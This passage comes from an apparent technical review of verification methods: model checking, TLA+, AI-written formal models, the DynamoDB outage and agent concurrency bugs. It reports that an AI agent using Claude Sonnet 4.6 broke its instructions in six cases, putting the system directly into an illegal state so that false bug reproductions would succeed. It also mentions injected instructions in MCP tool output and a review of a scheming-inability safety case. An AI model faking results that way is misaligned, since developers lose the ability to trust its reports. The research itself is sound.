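If the budget code still contains the refund, "send 1, time out 1" is enough to expose it, because the code then has two units available and the safe protocol has one. If the tester compares only the number of payments, the code and the formal model agree until the sixth command of the seven-step run, when request 3 lands in the code. Differential testing misses differences in variables that the tester doesn't compare, and differences that appear only after command sequences that the tester doesn't try.

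Davis and colleagues had much more success with this approach on another product, MongoDB Realm Sync, which lets people edit data offline and merges their changes later. The company was rewriting the server in Go while keeping the older C++ code in its clients, and the two had to merge changes identically. The hardest part was a set of 21 rules for combining edits to lists, for example when one person deletes an item that another changes.

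The team spent about 40 hours translating the C++ rules into TLA+, then generated test cases for both the C++ and Go versions from the states that TLC explored. This was practical because the same edits should always give the same result. But in the database server, a new leader can take over at any moment, so a test would have to force the server to follow a particular order of events.

A formal model translated from code can repeat the code's mistakes. If a C++ rule was wrong, the generated tests might require the Go version to be wrong in the same way. The team had some protection because TLC also checked that all clients end up with the same data once they have merged their changes, but a wrong rule that gave every client the same wrong list would still pass that check.

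### Turning counterexamples into tests

When a model checker finds a counterexample, a tester can try to make the code follow the same steps. For the unsafe budget protocol, the test would use a simulated payment service that holds back request 1 until the controller has sent the other two. If the code makes three payments, it has the fault. If it doesn't, the formal model may be wrong, or the test may have failed to force the right timing.

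This method can confirm a fault, but a model check that passes produces no counterexample to replay. A designer who checks only the safe protocol therefore gets no test that would reveal a refund left in the code.

Zheng and Zhang use replay to test agent protocols. They build their formal models from the protocols' written rules, so a mismatch may mean that an implementation violates the protocol. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, they extracted 37 rules from eight documents and recorded whether each was a requirement or a recommendation. Adapter programs then translate each step of a counterexample into a real call, such as listing a server's tools or running one.

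Model checking five protocols against 11 security principles produced 33 violations. Many of these principles go beyond what the protocols require, so a violation may show only that a protocol lacks a protection Zheng and Zhang consider necessary. A clearer failure is that MCP requires servers to sanitize tool output, which could contain malicious instructions, but the reference software does not sanitize it.

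Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on reference software and official servers, and say that these confirmed violations in real implementations. They are withholding the detailed results while they notify developers, so readers can't yet tell how many of the 33 violations also occur in running code. Their adapters can also run against a simulated server, which is useful for repeatable tests but provides no evidence about a real server.

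### A restaurant's payment system

In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) applied several of these methods to software that handles real payments at a restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. The register, the card terminal and the payment company Finix have to agree on whether a customer has paid. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it polls Finix for updates every two seconds.

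The code contains an explicit table of states and allowed changes, which made the core of a formal model fairly easy to derive. Claude models wrote the formal model in TLA+, citing the lines of code behind each part. The core's 157 lines describe how each action changes the register's state. Another 373 lines describe the register's surroundings, including Finix, the network, the customers and the staff.

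To test the core, Dubray recorded the register's state before and after each action in 23 scenarios, which gave 101 pairs. The core produced the correct second state for every pair. Removing either of two important rules made it fail exactly the three pairs intended to test that rule. The model of the surroundings had no comparable test. The evidence for it was the cited code and the fact that Dubray had reproduced some of its predictions.

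TLC found no violations when the only failures were those that the code already aimed to handle, such as lost replies. Dubray then added five other possibilities one at a time, and each led to a violation. The whole audit found seven gaps, and the most serious resembles the late landing in the budget example:

1. The register asks Finix to create a charge.
2. A staff member cancels the payment while that request is still on its way. The terminal has nothing to cancel yet, and the register marks the payment as cancelled.
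3. Finix then creates the charge, and the customer taps a card.
4. The customer has paid, but the register has not saved the information that its recovery process would need to find the payment.

Another gap appears when Finix approves only part of an amount. In two test runs, the code recorded payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. Dubray reproduced three of the seven gaps by running the original code with an emulator, a program that imitates Finix.

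Dubray also sent a duplicate request to the sandbox, Finix's own test service. Finix rejected the duplicate, as the code expected, but put the existing payment's ID in a different part of the reply from where the code looked for it. As a result, the code for recovering from duplicates could never run. The emulator and the formal model shared the code's error about Finix, because the emulator put the ID where the code looked and the model assumed that the code would find it.

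Besides hiding one defect, the shared mistake had exaggerated one of the seven gaps. In the formal model, the register could lose track of a charge if a failed status check followed a duplicate request. With Finix's actual reply, the code never reaches that check. Instead, it leaves the payment to a slower recovery process.

More recorded runs with the same emulator would not have helped. In the budget example, the code, the simulated payment service and the formal model might all assume that each request takes effect at most once. Checking that assumption requires the real payment service or good evidence about it. Even Dubray's sandbox test left some uncertainty, because it did not use a physical card and covered only one version of the Finix service.

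Dubray's first patch removed all the original counterexamples, but a new model check found a bookkeeping error in the patch. A second patch passed with all five added possibilities enabled together. A larger formal model, with two payment attempts for the same order, showed that the original code could let staff charge a customer twice without noticing. The first formal model had only one payment attempt, so checking it could not have revealed this double charge.

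The audit took about a day, far less than such work has usually required. But Dubray owns the restaurant and built the system, and Claude models both wrote and audited the payment code. Dubray lists this as a limitation and calls for someone independent to repeat the audit.

### Formal models written by AI

If AI models can write accurate formal models, many more teams could use these checks. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on eleven real systems. An AI model must describe each system's code in TLA+. The benchmark measures whether the description has valid syntax, whether TLC can run it, whether it matches recorded runs of the code, and whether it satisfies the system's invariants. The conformance score is the share of the code's logged actions that trace validation covers without an error.

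In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on conformance for a spinlock, a simple mechanism that lets one thread at a time use shared data. It scored 7.69% for etcd's version of Raft, a protocol for electing leaders and copying logs. Translating the code statement by statement raised the Raft score to 15.38%. The other three AI models did not reach the conformance test on etcd because their descriptions had syntax errors or did not run properly.

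*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article by the team developing these tools, reports that by May 2026 newer models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. The models often described a textbook protocol instead of the code they were given. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both, so it could reach states that never occur in the real system.

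Later in 2026, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, obtained much better results by giving AI agents a way to test and repair their work. Specula's agents write a formal model, add logging to the code, replay the logs, and revise the formal model when a log doesn't fit. The team used SysMoBench's measures on five systems, including MongoDB:

| Method | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
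| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 17% |

SIGOPS reports that Specula also achieves full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench's own tasks. These scores cover only the recorded runs. In one test of an operating system's locks, for example, the runs never used a particular kind of lock upgrade, so they provided no evidence about it.

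An agent can also make a recorded run fit the formal model by loosening the model too much. While modeling the database Kudu, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The recorded run then fit the model, but model checking showed that a delayed message could erase a committed entry. The correct repair was to overwrite entries only when they conflict with the message. Specula therefore model-checks each repaired model before accepting it.

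Dubray's study gives another reason for caution about high scores. Claude Fable 5 wrote the core of the payment model 15 times, in three formats, and matched all 101 recorded pairs every time. But the code's explicit table made the core unusually easy to derive, and according to Dubray, all seven gaps were in the failure handling around it.

Specula also tries to reproduce each violation in the code, for instance by adding pauses that force events into the right order. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led the agents to correct the formal model or its invariants. Without this step, a developer would have had to rule out roughly one false alarm for every real bug.

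Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. Checking a system took a median of 3.69 hours and cost a median of $57. The agents found about a fifth of the bugs while reading and modeling the code, before any model checking.

The results still depend heavily on the AI model. On the same five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, 10 with Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage, and the agent eventually recognized 33 of them as false. For the other six, it broke its instructions by putting the running system directly into an illegal state to make the reproduction succeed.

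## Failures in deployed systems: what earlier assurance missed

All the evidence so far rests on assumptions, and a failure in a deployed system can show which of them was wrong. Amazon's DynamoDB is a useful case because its engineers had tested it heavily and had used TLA+ on parts of it for more than a decade. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could not connect to DynamoDB.

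### The DynamoDB outage

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon changes these addresses constantly as it adds capacity and as machines fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two components that do this automatically. A planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers that should receive traffic and each one's share. Three enactors in separate locations apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Any one of them can do the whole job, so updates continue if the others fail.

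Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. It then works through a list of endpoints, the names that customers connect to. When it has finished, it deletes any plans that are much older than the one it has just applied. The outage happened in five steps:

1. One enactor checked its plan, began to apply it, and fell far behind.
2. The planner produced many newer plans.
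3. A second enactor applied one of the newest plans to every endpoint and started its clean-up.
4. The first enactor reached the main regional endpoint and applied its old plan there, overwriting the newer one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind, which removed every address for the regional endpoint.

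From then on, DNS lookups for DynamoDB returned an empty answer. No enactor could install another plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They finished at 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

Other Amazon services took until the following afternoon to recover. For example, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew its leases on a large number of them at once. This took so long that leases timed out before the system could finish, and it stopped making progress. Preventing the DNS race would have avoided the trigger but left the weakness in lease recovery.

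In a later talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explains two points that Amazon's summary leaves vague. One is why an enactor was delayed. An enactor needs a lock to update an endpoint, and if another enactor holds the lock, it waits and tries again. Normally the three enactors get the lock about equally often, but this time one of them missed it several times in a row. The lock stopped two enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time, but it did not ensure that the enactor holding it had a recent plan.

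The other is the failure to recover. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* criticizes the official summary for giving this bug a single sentence. According to Craig Howard, every update also saved the previously active plan in a rollback record, so that operators could return to it. With the active plan gone, the code tried to point the rollback record at nothing, which it could not handle. The plan update and the rollback update had to succeed or fail together, so every new plan failed too.

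The Surfing Complexity blog post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that the redundant enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record were all meant to improve reliability. Each is a sensible precaution, and the outage came from how they interacted. Testing the clean-up alone, for instance, would have shown that it correctly deletes very old plans.

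### Two formal models of the race

Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025) described the race in Spin's modeling language in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*. The model has one planner, which sends out numbered plans, and two enactors. Each enactor takes a plan, checks that it is newer than the active plan, makes it active, and deletes much older plans.

Younas's first invariant was that DNS must stay valid even when the active plan is older than the newest one applied so far. After rereading Amazon's summary, Younas added a simpler invariant, that the active plan must never be one that has been deleted. Spin found essentially the same violation of both. In the run for the first invariant, the faster enactor applies plan 4 and begins cleaning up, the slower one makes plan 3 active, and the faster one then deletes plan 3.

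Spin had stored 23,201 states and reached a search depth of 285 steps when it reported this violation. The depth is a poor measure of how complicated the race is, because Spin normally searches depth-first and the first counterexample it finds can be much longer than necessary.

*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (Demirbas, 2025) describes a TLA+ model that began as a ChatGPT translation of Younas's model. The translation treated everything an enactor does with a plan as one indivisible step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once Demirbas split the work into three steps: receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

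Demirbas tells the resulting counterexample in words and gives no length. If the planner issues three plans and the clean-up deletes any plan at least two versions older than the one just applied, it takes 11 steps:

| Step | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Planner issues plans 1, 2 and 3 | none | none |
| 4. Enactor 1 receives plan 1 | none | none |
| 5. Enactor 2 receives plan 2 | none | none |
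| 6. Enactor 2 applies plan 2 | 2 | none |
| 7. Enactor 2 cleans up | 2 | none |
| 8. Enactor 2 receives plan 3 | 2 | none |
| 9. Enactor 2 applies plan 3 | 3 | none |
| 10. Enactor 1 applies plan 1, late | 1 | none |
| 11. Enactor 2 cleans up | 1 | 1 |

The three enactor steps, as Demirbas describes them, don't include Amazon's check that a plan is newer. Adding the check to the receive step would not prevent this run, because no plan is active yet when enactor 1 receives plan 1. Adding it to the apply step would stop the run at step 10 if nothing can happen between the check and the change. Younas repaired the Spin model similarly, by making the relevant statements run as one step. A real enactor can't apply a whole plan in one step, because it has to update many endpoints and may wait for a lock at each.

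This race needs only two enactors and three plans if the clean-up's age limit is also small. If a designer copied a limit of 30 versions from the real system but checked only five plans, no plan would be old enough to delete, and the check would pass. The check of ten requests against a budget of 10 passed for the same reason.

Both formal models simplify the system in other ways. They send each plan to only one enactor, whereas Amazon's three enactors all work from the same plans. They also leave out the locks, the separate endpoints and the rollback record. Leaving out the locks matters little here, because the checker lets an enactor fall behind by any amount for any reason. But without the rollback record, neither model can show why the system failed to repair itself.

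### Whether model checking would have prevented it

After the outage, a member of the TLA+ mailing list asked whether TLA+ could have prevented it, given that Amazon uses it for DynamoDB. Felipe replied in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* that using TLA+ for DynamoDB does not mean Amazon had checked every part of it. Checking and then updating DNS records in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody thought it would cause trouble. Craig Howard confirms that the team had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of the DNS update process.

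Younas and Demirbas knew which component had failed and how. Before the outage, an engineer would have had to choose the DNS software from many components, treat the check, the update and the clean-up as separate steps, and allow for an enactor falling far behind. ChatGPT's translation got the separate steps wrong even though it started from a model that contained the race. A model checker would have found the race quickly given the right description, but much of that description came from knowing how the outage had happened.

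The DynamoDB team later built its own TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, an AI assistant. The original design turned out to be correct, but over the years the code had departed from it in small details that introduced the race. In Kazuya's transcript, Craig Howard says that a formal model at the beginning "wouldn't necessarily have helped". Surfing Complexity makes the stronger claim that checking the original design could not have found the race, because the race did not exist yet.

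That argument applies to a single check at the design stage. If the team had updated a formal model with every change to the code, a later check might have caught the race. Trace validation might also have caught it, if the changed details appeared in the logs of ordinary runs. Either method would have required years of maintenance on software that seemed to work well.

The team also asked Amazon Q to compare the formal model with the code that was running on the day of the outage. It found the differences that led to the race, along with some harmless ones, such as the model's fixed list of plans. After the team fixed the code, a second comparison supported the repair. This method found differences quickly, but it does not prove that the code refines the model. While analysing the logs, Amazon Q had pointed to a failure that occurred more than a minute after the outage began and was an effect,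 not the cause.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch this failure. Craig Howard says that a unit test could run a million times without producing this sequence, and that engineers who see a rare failure may rerun the test and forget about it. A simulator that controls timing could force the sequence, but only if its developers include the clean-up in the simulation and let an enactor run very late.

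### How large a system a failure needs

It takes more than one outage to show whether small scopes usually suffice. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They chose the failures at random from reports that developers had confirmed and rated as serious. For each, they worked out the smallest number of nodes, or machines, on which the right events would always cause it.

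One node was enough for 37% of the failures, two for 84% and three for 98%. The only failure that needed more than ten occurred when over 1,024 clients connected to Redis at once, which exceeded an operating system limit, and Redis mishandled the resulting error.

Three or fewer events, such as starting a service, writing a file or losing contact with a machine, were also enough to cause 90% of the failures. But 77% needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. In one HDFS failure, a user uploaded a block of data, which put the block on a list for copying. The user then added to the block, which changed its version number without updating the list. When a second storage machine started, the first did not copy the block because the version numbers didn't match, so only one copy existed.

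These results support the small-scope hypothesis for the number of machines. They give much less support for limiting the length of a run or the amount of data, since 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Testers can sometimes reproduce such failures sooner by lowering a limit. For instance, HBase splits a table when it grows past a certain size, and a test can force a split early. Similarly, a formal model with a limit of two connections could represent the Redis failure with three clients, but its designer would have to know that the limit exists.

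Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, which means that they cut off all or most users or lost most of their data. Of these, 92% came from mishandled non-fatal errors, the figure that Brooker and Desai cite. Some of the mistakes were very simple:

- In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the code for handling the error did nothing useful, shut down the whole cluster unnecessarily, or contained a note that someone still had to write it. One unfinished handler left jobs hanging in a cluster of 4,000 machines.
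- In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty part of the handler would have exposed the mistake.
- In the remaining 34%, the mistake was more complex. For example, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block it read from HDFS was corrupt. HDFS believed it and marked good data as lost.

The code for DynamoDB's rollback record fits this pattern, because it turned one bad update into an outage that the system could not repair.

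Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a tool that looks for the simplest of these mistakes. It would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. In the then-current versions of nine systems, it found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable pieces of code, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these by publication. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond the sample.

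The exact percentages are less certain. With only 48 catastrophic failures, a 95% interval for the 92% runs from about 80% to 97%, even if we treat those failures as a simple random sample. Of the 48, 21 came from HBase and only 2 from Cassandra. The team also took about 40 failures from each system, although HBase had nearly five times as many reports as Redis, so the combined figures don't describe the average report.

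The sample could also make small scopes look better than they are, because it includes only failures that developers reported, understood and resolved. A failure that needs 50 machines and an unusual delay is harder to diagnose, so developers may be more likely to leave it unexplained. The share among all failures could therefore be lower than 98%.

### Bugs around verified protocols

Proof removes the need for a small scope but still depends on assumptions about everything outside the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for places where those assumptions fail, spending more than eight months reviewing and testing three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep several servers in agreement, using versions of Paxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores data under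 causal consistency, a weaker rule that nobody should see an effect without its cause.

The team found 16 bugs and no mistakes in the protocols themselves:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program was correct |
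| Specifications | 2 | An assertion in a Chapar example repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail |

Several of these failures correspond to assumptions in the budget proof. Chapar's protocol assumes a reliable network, but its servers used a communication method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite a newer one, and a client might then see a reply without the request that caused it. A duplicated payment request would undermine the budget proof in the same way. The assertion in the Chapar example passes vacuously.

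One of the 11 bugs involved code that Verdi had generated from its verified source. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack space, and the leading server crashed. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use. A test with a small scope would also have missed this bug.

The team changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the altered program still passed verification. In mutation testing terms, the altered program is a surviving mutant that reveals a gap in the specification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they did not read their specification as promising protection against repeats, which the application could provide itself. Whether or not the gap counts as a bug, an operator who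 read the proof as a guarantee against double payment would have been wrong.

Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They suggested ways to meet that assumption, such as having servers acknowledge messages. Their reply is consistent with the bug report, since the theorem was true but the deployed network code did not meet its conditions.

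Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, which suggests that proof prevents a kind of mistake that experienced teams still make. About 98% of the reported bugs were elsewhere, including 230 in local storage and 160 in management tools. Protocol bugs may do more damage than most, so these counts don't show how much risk a protocol proof removes.

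The team warns against comparing the number of bugs in the two groups, because the unverified systems were larger, had far more users and features, and had been through years of real use. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) argues that the useful comparison is between methods given equal resources. The study does not show whether a team that spends a year on proof produces more reliable software than one that spends a year on testing, and three research prototypes are too few to give a general rate of bugs in verified systems.

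### Lost updates between agents

AI agents that share information can fail in much the same way as DynamoDB's enactors. An agent reads some data, an AI model takes seconds or minutes to decide what to do, and the data may have changed by the time the agent acts. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the invented example of an AI travel agent that reads a trip date of 14 June. The user moves the trip to 21 June while the agent is preparing the booking, and the agent books the old date.

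A related problem is the lost update, where one write erases another. For example, two racing copies of the budget controller may both read "2 available", write "1 available" and send a request. The record then still shows one unit available, which would allow a third request.

Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an open-source agent application from ByteDance. Users had reported that a to-do list appeared while the agent was working and vanished when it finished. Deer-flow runs on LangGraph, a popular framework in which the parts of an agent system share named pieces of data. By default, a new value replaces the old one. A later part of the program sent an update with an empty to-do list, which erased the existing list without an error message.

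In Khan's test, two to-do items disappeared under the default rule. Both survived when a function called a reducer combined the old and new values. The reducer then caused another problem because a second component had declared the same list with a different type. Khan also proved that, in a formal model of LangGraph's updates, a reducer that appends every new value never loses one. The proof covers only the update rule, not the rest of the framework.

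This bug doesn't depend on unlucky timing, because the empty update always comes later. A single ordinary scenario would expose it if the test checks the list at the end of the run. Timing did matter in another experiment, in which Khan asked four agents to each add a line at the same time to the same block of memory in Letta, a different agent framework. Over six rounds, Letta lost 18 of the 24 additions, as would happen if only the last write in each round survived. Letta's documentation warns about such losses and advises giving each agent its own section.

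LangGraph can also carry out an agent's actions in the wrong order. Khan gave AI models five tools to create a database, prepare it, fill it, index it and open it to users, in that order. If a model requests several tools at once, LangGraph starts them together, and the fastest finishes first. In some runs, the system sent users to a database that did not exist yet. The tools were simulated, with artificial delays, but the framework and the models' requests were real.

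How often this happened depended on the model. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, requested several tools at once in all 30 of its runs, and 22 of them finished in the wrong order. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one tool at a time, which avoided the problem. A designer who tested only with Haiku could see no failures until they changed the model. When Khan made LangGraph wait for each tool to finish before starting the next, the order was correct in all 33 runs with several requests.

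In the conversation history, LangGraph lists the tools' results in the order of the requests, whatever order the tools finished in. It did so in all 33 of these runs, so an oracle that reads only this history would pass every run and miss the mistake. To detect it, the oracle would have to check when each tool took effect.

### Failures that leave no record

None of this shows how often agents fail this way in use. Khan found 34 projects outside LangGraph's own whose issue pages mention the error LangGraph gives when two parts of a program write to the same data at once. Developers do run into the problem, then, but the count leaves out lost updates that produced no error, and nobody knows how many runs those projects completed without trouble. In Khan's tests of example programs, an agent acted on outdated information in 90 of 100 runs of a program with shared data and in none of 500 runs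 of programs without shared data, so a single overall rate would mean little.

Incident studies also can't measure how many failures a method prevents. Suppose a company has 100 components with one race in each, and it model-checks 50 of them. The checks find 45 races before release. Later incidents reveal the 5 they missed and the 50 in the unchecked components. Someone who studied only those 5 would learn that model checking can miss a race, but not that it caught 90% of the races in the components it checked.

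Comparing the 5 with the 50 would help only if the two groups of components were equally risky. Companies tend to check the components that worry them most, so checked components could have more incidents than unchecked ones even if the checks work well. The DynamoDB outage shows that one unchecked component failed, but not how many outages Amazon's other formal models have prevented.

The figures from Yuan and colleagues have the same limitation. Their sample contains only failures that reached users, so every one of them had got past the developers' tests. They also note that they could not observe the many errors that the software handled correctly. So the chance that any one error leads to a catastrophe may be tiny, even though bad error handling caused 92% of the catastrophic failures.

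Teams can recover some of this information by recording the bugs they catch before release, as Amazon did with the 16 issues in ShardStore, but nobody can be sure which of those bugs would have caused a failure. Failures that go unnoticed are harder to count. An overspend, for example, produces no error message, so the operator will find it only by comparing the payment service's records with the limit.

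## Combining several kinds of evidence in one argument

Each method leaves something unchecked, so a careful designer uses several. Zhu and Wang's budget study, the source of the two-payment example, has a written proof, two formal models, a JavaScript version of one of them, a prototype that the team crashed on purpose, a separate checker and two mutants. Zhu and Wang also state what each of these fails to establish.

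### What the budget study claims

The full protocol does more than the simplified one. A budget can have several parts, such as dollars and paid calls, and agents can pass pieces of it to agents on other machines. Every unit is in one of six conditions:

- **Available (A).** An agent may spend it.
- **In transit (T).** One machine has given it up and another has not yet accepted it.
- **Reserved (R).** It belongs to a request that the controller has not yet released for sending.
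- **Quarantined (Q).** It belongs to a request that may have gone out, with an unknown outcome.
- **Committed (C).** It paid for something.
- **Forfeited (F).** The operator has given it up for good because nobody could find out what happened.

The main invariant is that the six amounts always add up to the budget issued, B:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B

This extends the condition from the simplified proof, available + sent + landed = B. But it concerns only the protocol's own records, and a payment that never entered those records would not disturb it. A further invariant therefore ties the records to the payments. All payments must pass through a program called the gateway, and each one it observes must belong to exactly one recorded request, with no two payments sharing a request. It follows that

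actual charges of settled payments + maximum charges of unresolved requests ≤ C + Q + F ≤ B.

A timeout never moves a unit. Unlike the simplified safe protocol, the full one can recover a quarantined unit if the gateway certifies that the request has had no effect and never will have one. The gateway first puts up a fence and then rejects new requests from the unit's old holder. The fence alone is not enough, because a request that the gateway accepted earlier may still complete.

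The written proof treats each unit as a numbered token. Every token starts as available. Each permitted step moves a token from one place to another, so every token is always in exactly one place, and counting the tokens gives the equation. The gateway accepts a new request only while that request's tokens are in quarantine or forfeited, and it allows one payment per request. Different payments therefore use different tokens, so they can't total more than B.

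The proof has nine assumptions. An operator would mainly need to know that every database change happens completely or not at all, that the gateway can keep a charge within the reserved maximum, that its receipts and certificates are true, that the code follows the protocol, and that agents have no other way to pay. If the gateway reported a charge of zero for a payment that cost one unit, the ledger would still balance while the real spending went over the limit.

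### What each layer adds

One formal model covers payments, timeouts, crashes and the replacement of lost workers. With two units and two agents, TLC found 16,592 distinct states and no violation. The JavaScript version, which uses its own search program with the same limits, also found 16,592 states. The matching counts make it less likely that the rules were mistranslated into either language.

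Zhu and Wang warn that equal counts don't show that the two sets of states are the same. In the simplified budget example, the safe protocol has 19 states for three requests. If someone rewrote the formal model and mistakenly recorded timeouts instead of landings, each request would still have three possible conditions, so the count would again be 19. But no payment would ever land in this version, so the invariant would pass vacuously.

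Both versions of the payments model are also built so that a unit can't be in two places at once, even if the protocol is flawed. Checking that the amounts add up therefore tests little besides the bookkeeping. The written proof does not build in this restriction.

The other formal model, which can represent duplicate units, covers the merger of two branches of work, when one agent takes over both remaining budgets. If both remainders come from the same units, adding them counts those units twice. TLC found only 21 states and no violation. A three-state run contains a permitted merger, so the check did not pass merely because mergers never happen.

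The mutants test whether these checks can fail. In one, a timeout refunds the unit. The JavaScript search reached the unsafe refund in 3 steps and a payment not backed by any budget in 5, and TLC also detected this mutant. The other mutant merges budgets using old certificates instead of current holdings and skips the check for overlap. TLC found a six-state run in which 4 units were counted as 8. Because this mutant removes two protections, we can't tell from it whether removing only one would cause a violation.

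The prototype has two programs with separate SQLite databases, one for the budget and one that imitates a gateway. The team ran ten cases and killed a program nine times, for example just before and just after it saved a reservation. A checker that shares no code with the protocol or the formal models recomputed the invariants from the saved data. It found no violation in the ten cases and caught the refund mutant. It also verified 11 payment receipts but only one certificate that a request had no effect, so the prototype provides only one example of the riskiest operation, returning a unit after its request may have gone out.

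Zhu and Wang state the condition that every part of the code must meet to refine the protocol, and say that finite runs do not establish it. The layers also cover different features:

| Feature | Written proof | Formal models | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment lands after its timeout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget moves between machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two budgets merge | Yes | Yes | No |
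| One database change settles the last payment and replaces the old holder | Yes | No | Yes |
| A real payment service | Assumed | Assumed | Imitated |

The evidence on merging budgets is a handwritten proof and a formal model with 21 states. The crash tests add nothing to it. Outsiders can check the proof but can't rerun the model or the crash tests, because the team has not released its software. Both researchers work for Accentrust, which develops technology for governing agents.

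### Why the layers do not add up

Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of the faults they can detect, and that they miss them independently. Together they miss 0.1% of those faults. Now suppose that 5% of all faults lie in the specification that the checks share, where none of them can detect anything. The combined miss rate is then 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%. A fourth check of the same kind lowers it to about 5.01%.

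The TLA+ and JavaScript versions share a specification. Zhu and Wang call them separate encodings, "not independent conceptual specifications", and say that even the separate checker only reduces the risk of a shared mistake. They also decided what the proof, the formal models and the checker should count as a violation.

Their list of limitations includes a mistake that no layer would catch. The invariant applies to each issued budget separately. If an operator means to allow $500 in total but accidentally issues two budgets of $500, agents can spend $1,000 while both equations hold. The proof is still valid, TLC finds no violation, and the checker passes every record. The layers also can't catch an agent that pays directly with the company's card details, because those payments never reach the gateway.

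Evidence from outside the shared specification can expose such mistakes. In the restaurant audit, a request to the payment company's own test service did so.

### Recording claims and doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The method breaks the main claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and requires a reason why the smaller claims together are enough to support the main one. It also records defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

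An operator of the budget controller might claim that no more than two payments ever land, and support the claim like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe protocol never overspends | Written proof and a model check | Reserving a unit and sending the request are one step | The real controller can crash between them |
| The code follows the protocol | Logs from test runs match the formal model | The logs include every send and timeout | No test ran two copies of the controller |
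| Each request lands at most once | Test with duplicate requests | The controller never reuses an expired idempotency key | The payment service may delete keys after 24 hours |
| Money leaves only through the controller | Review of who has the card details | Nobody adds another route later | The agent can run commands on a machine that stores them |

The argument needs every one of its claims, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in the evidence for another. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that claim. If nobody can rule out that the agent can read the card details, the main claim is unsupported, however good the proof is.

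Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety arguments. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They found no definition of severe harm in the argument, and no statement of whether "the model" included its tools and memory.

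The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the argument's premises, one of which was that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012, without anyone hiding anything, after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. If the premise is wrong, tests showing that the model is bad at stealth are much weaker evidence that it is safe, even if every result is correct.

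### Whether confidence can be a number

A decision-maker who reads such an argument will want to know how sure to be. Suppose that a reviewer of the budget argument assigns probabilities of 99%, 90%, 95% and 95% to the four claims, in the order of the table. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is

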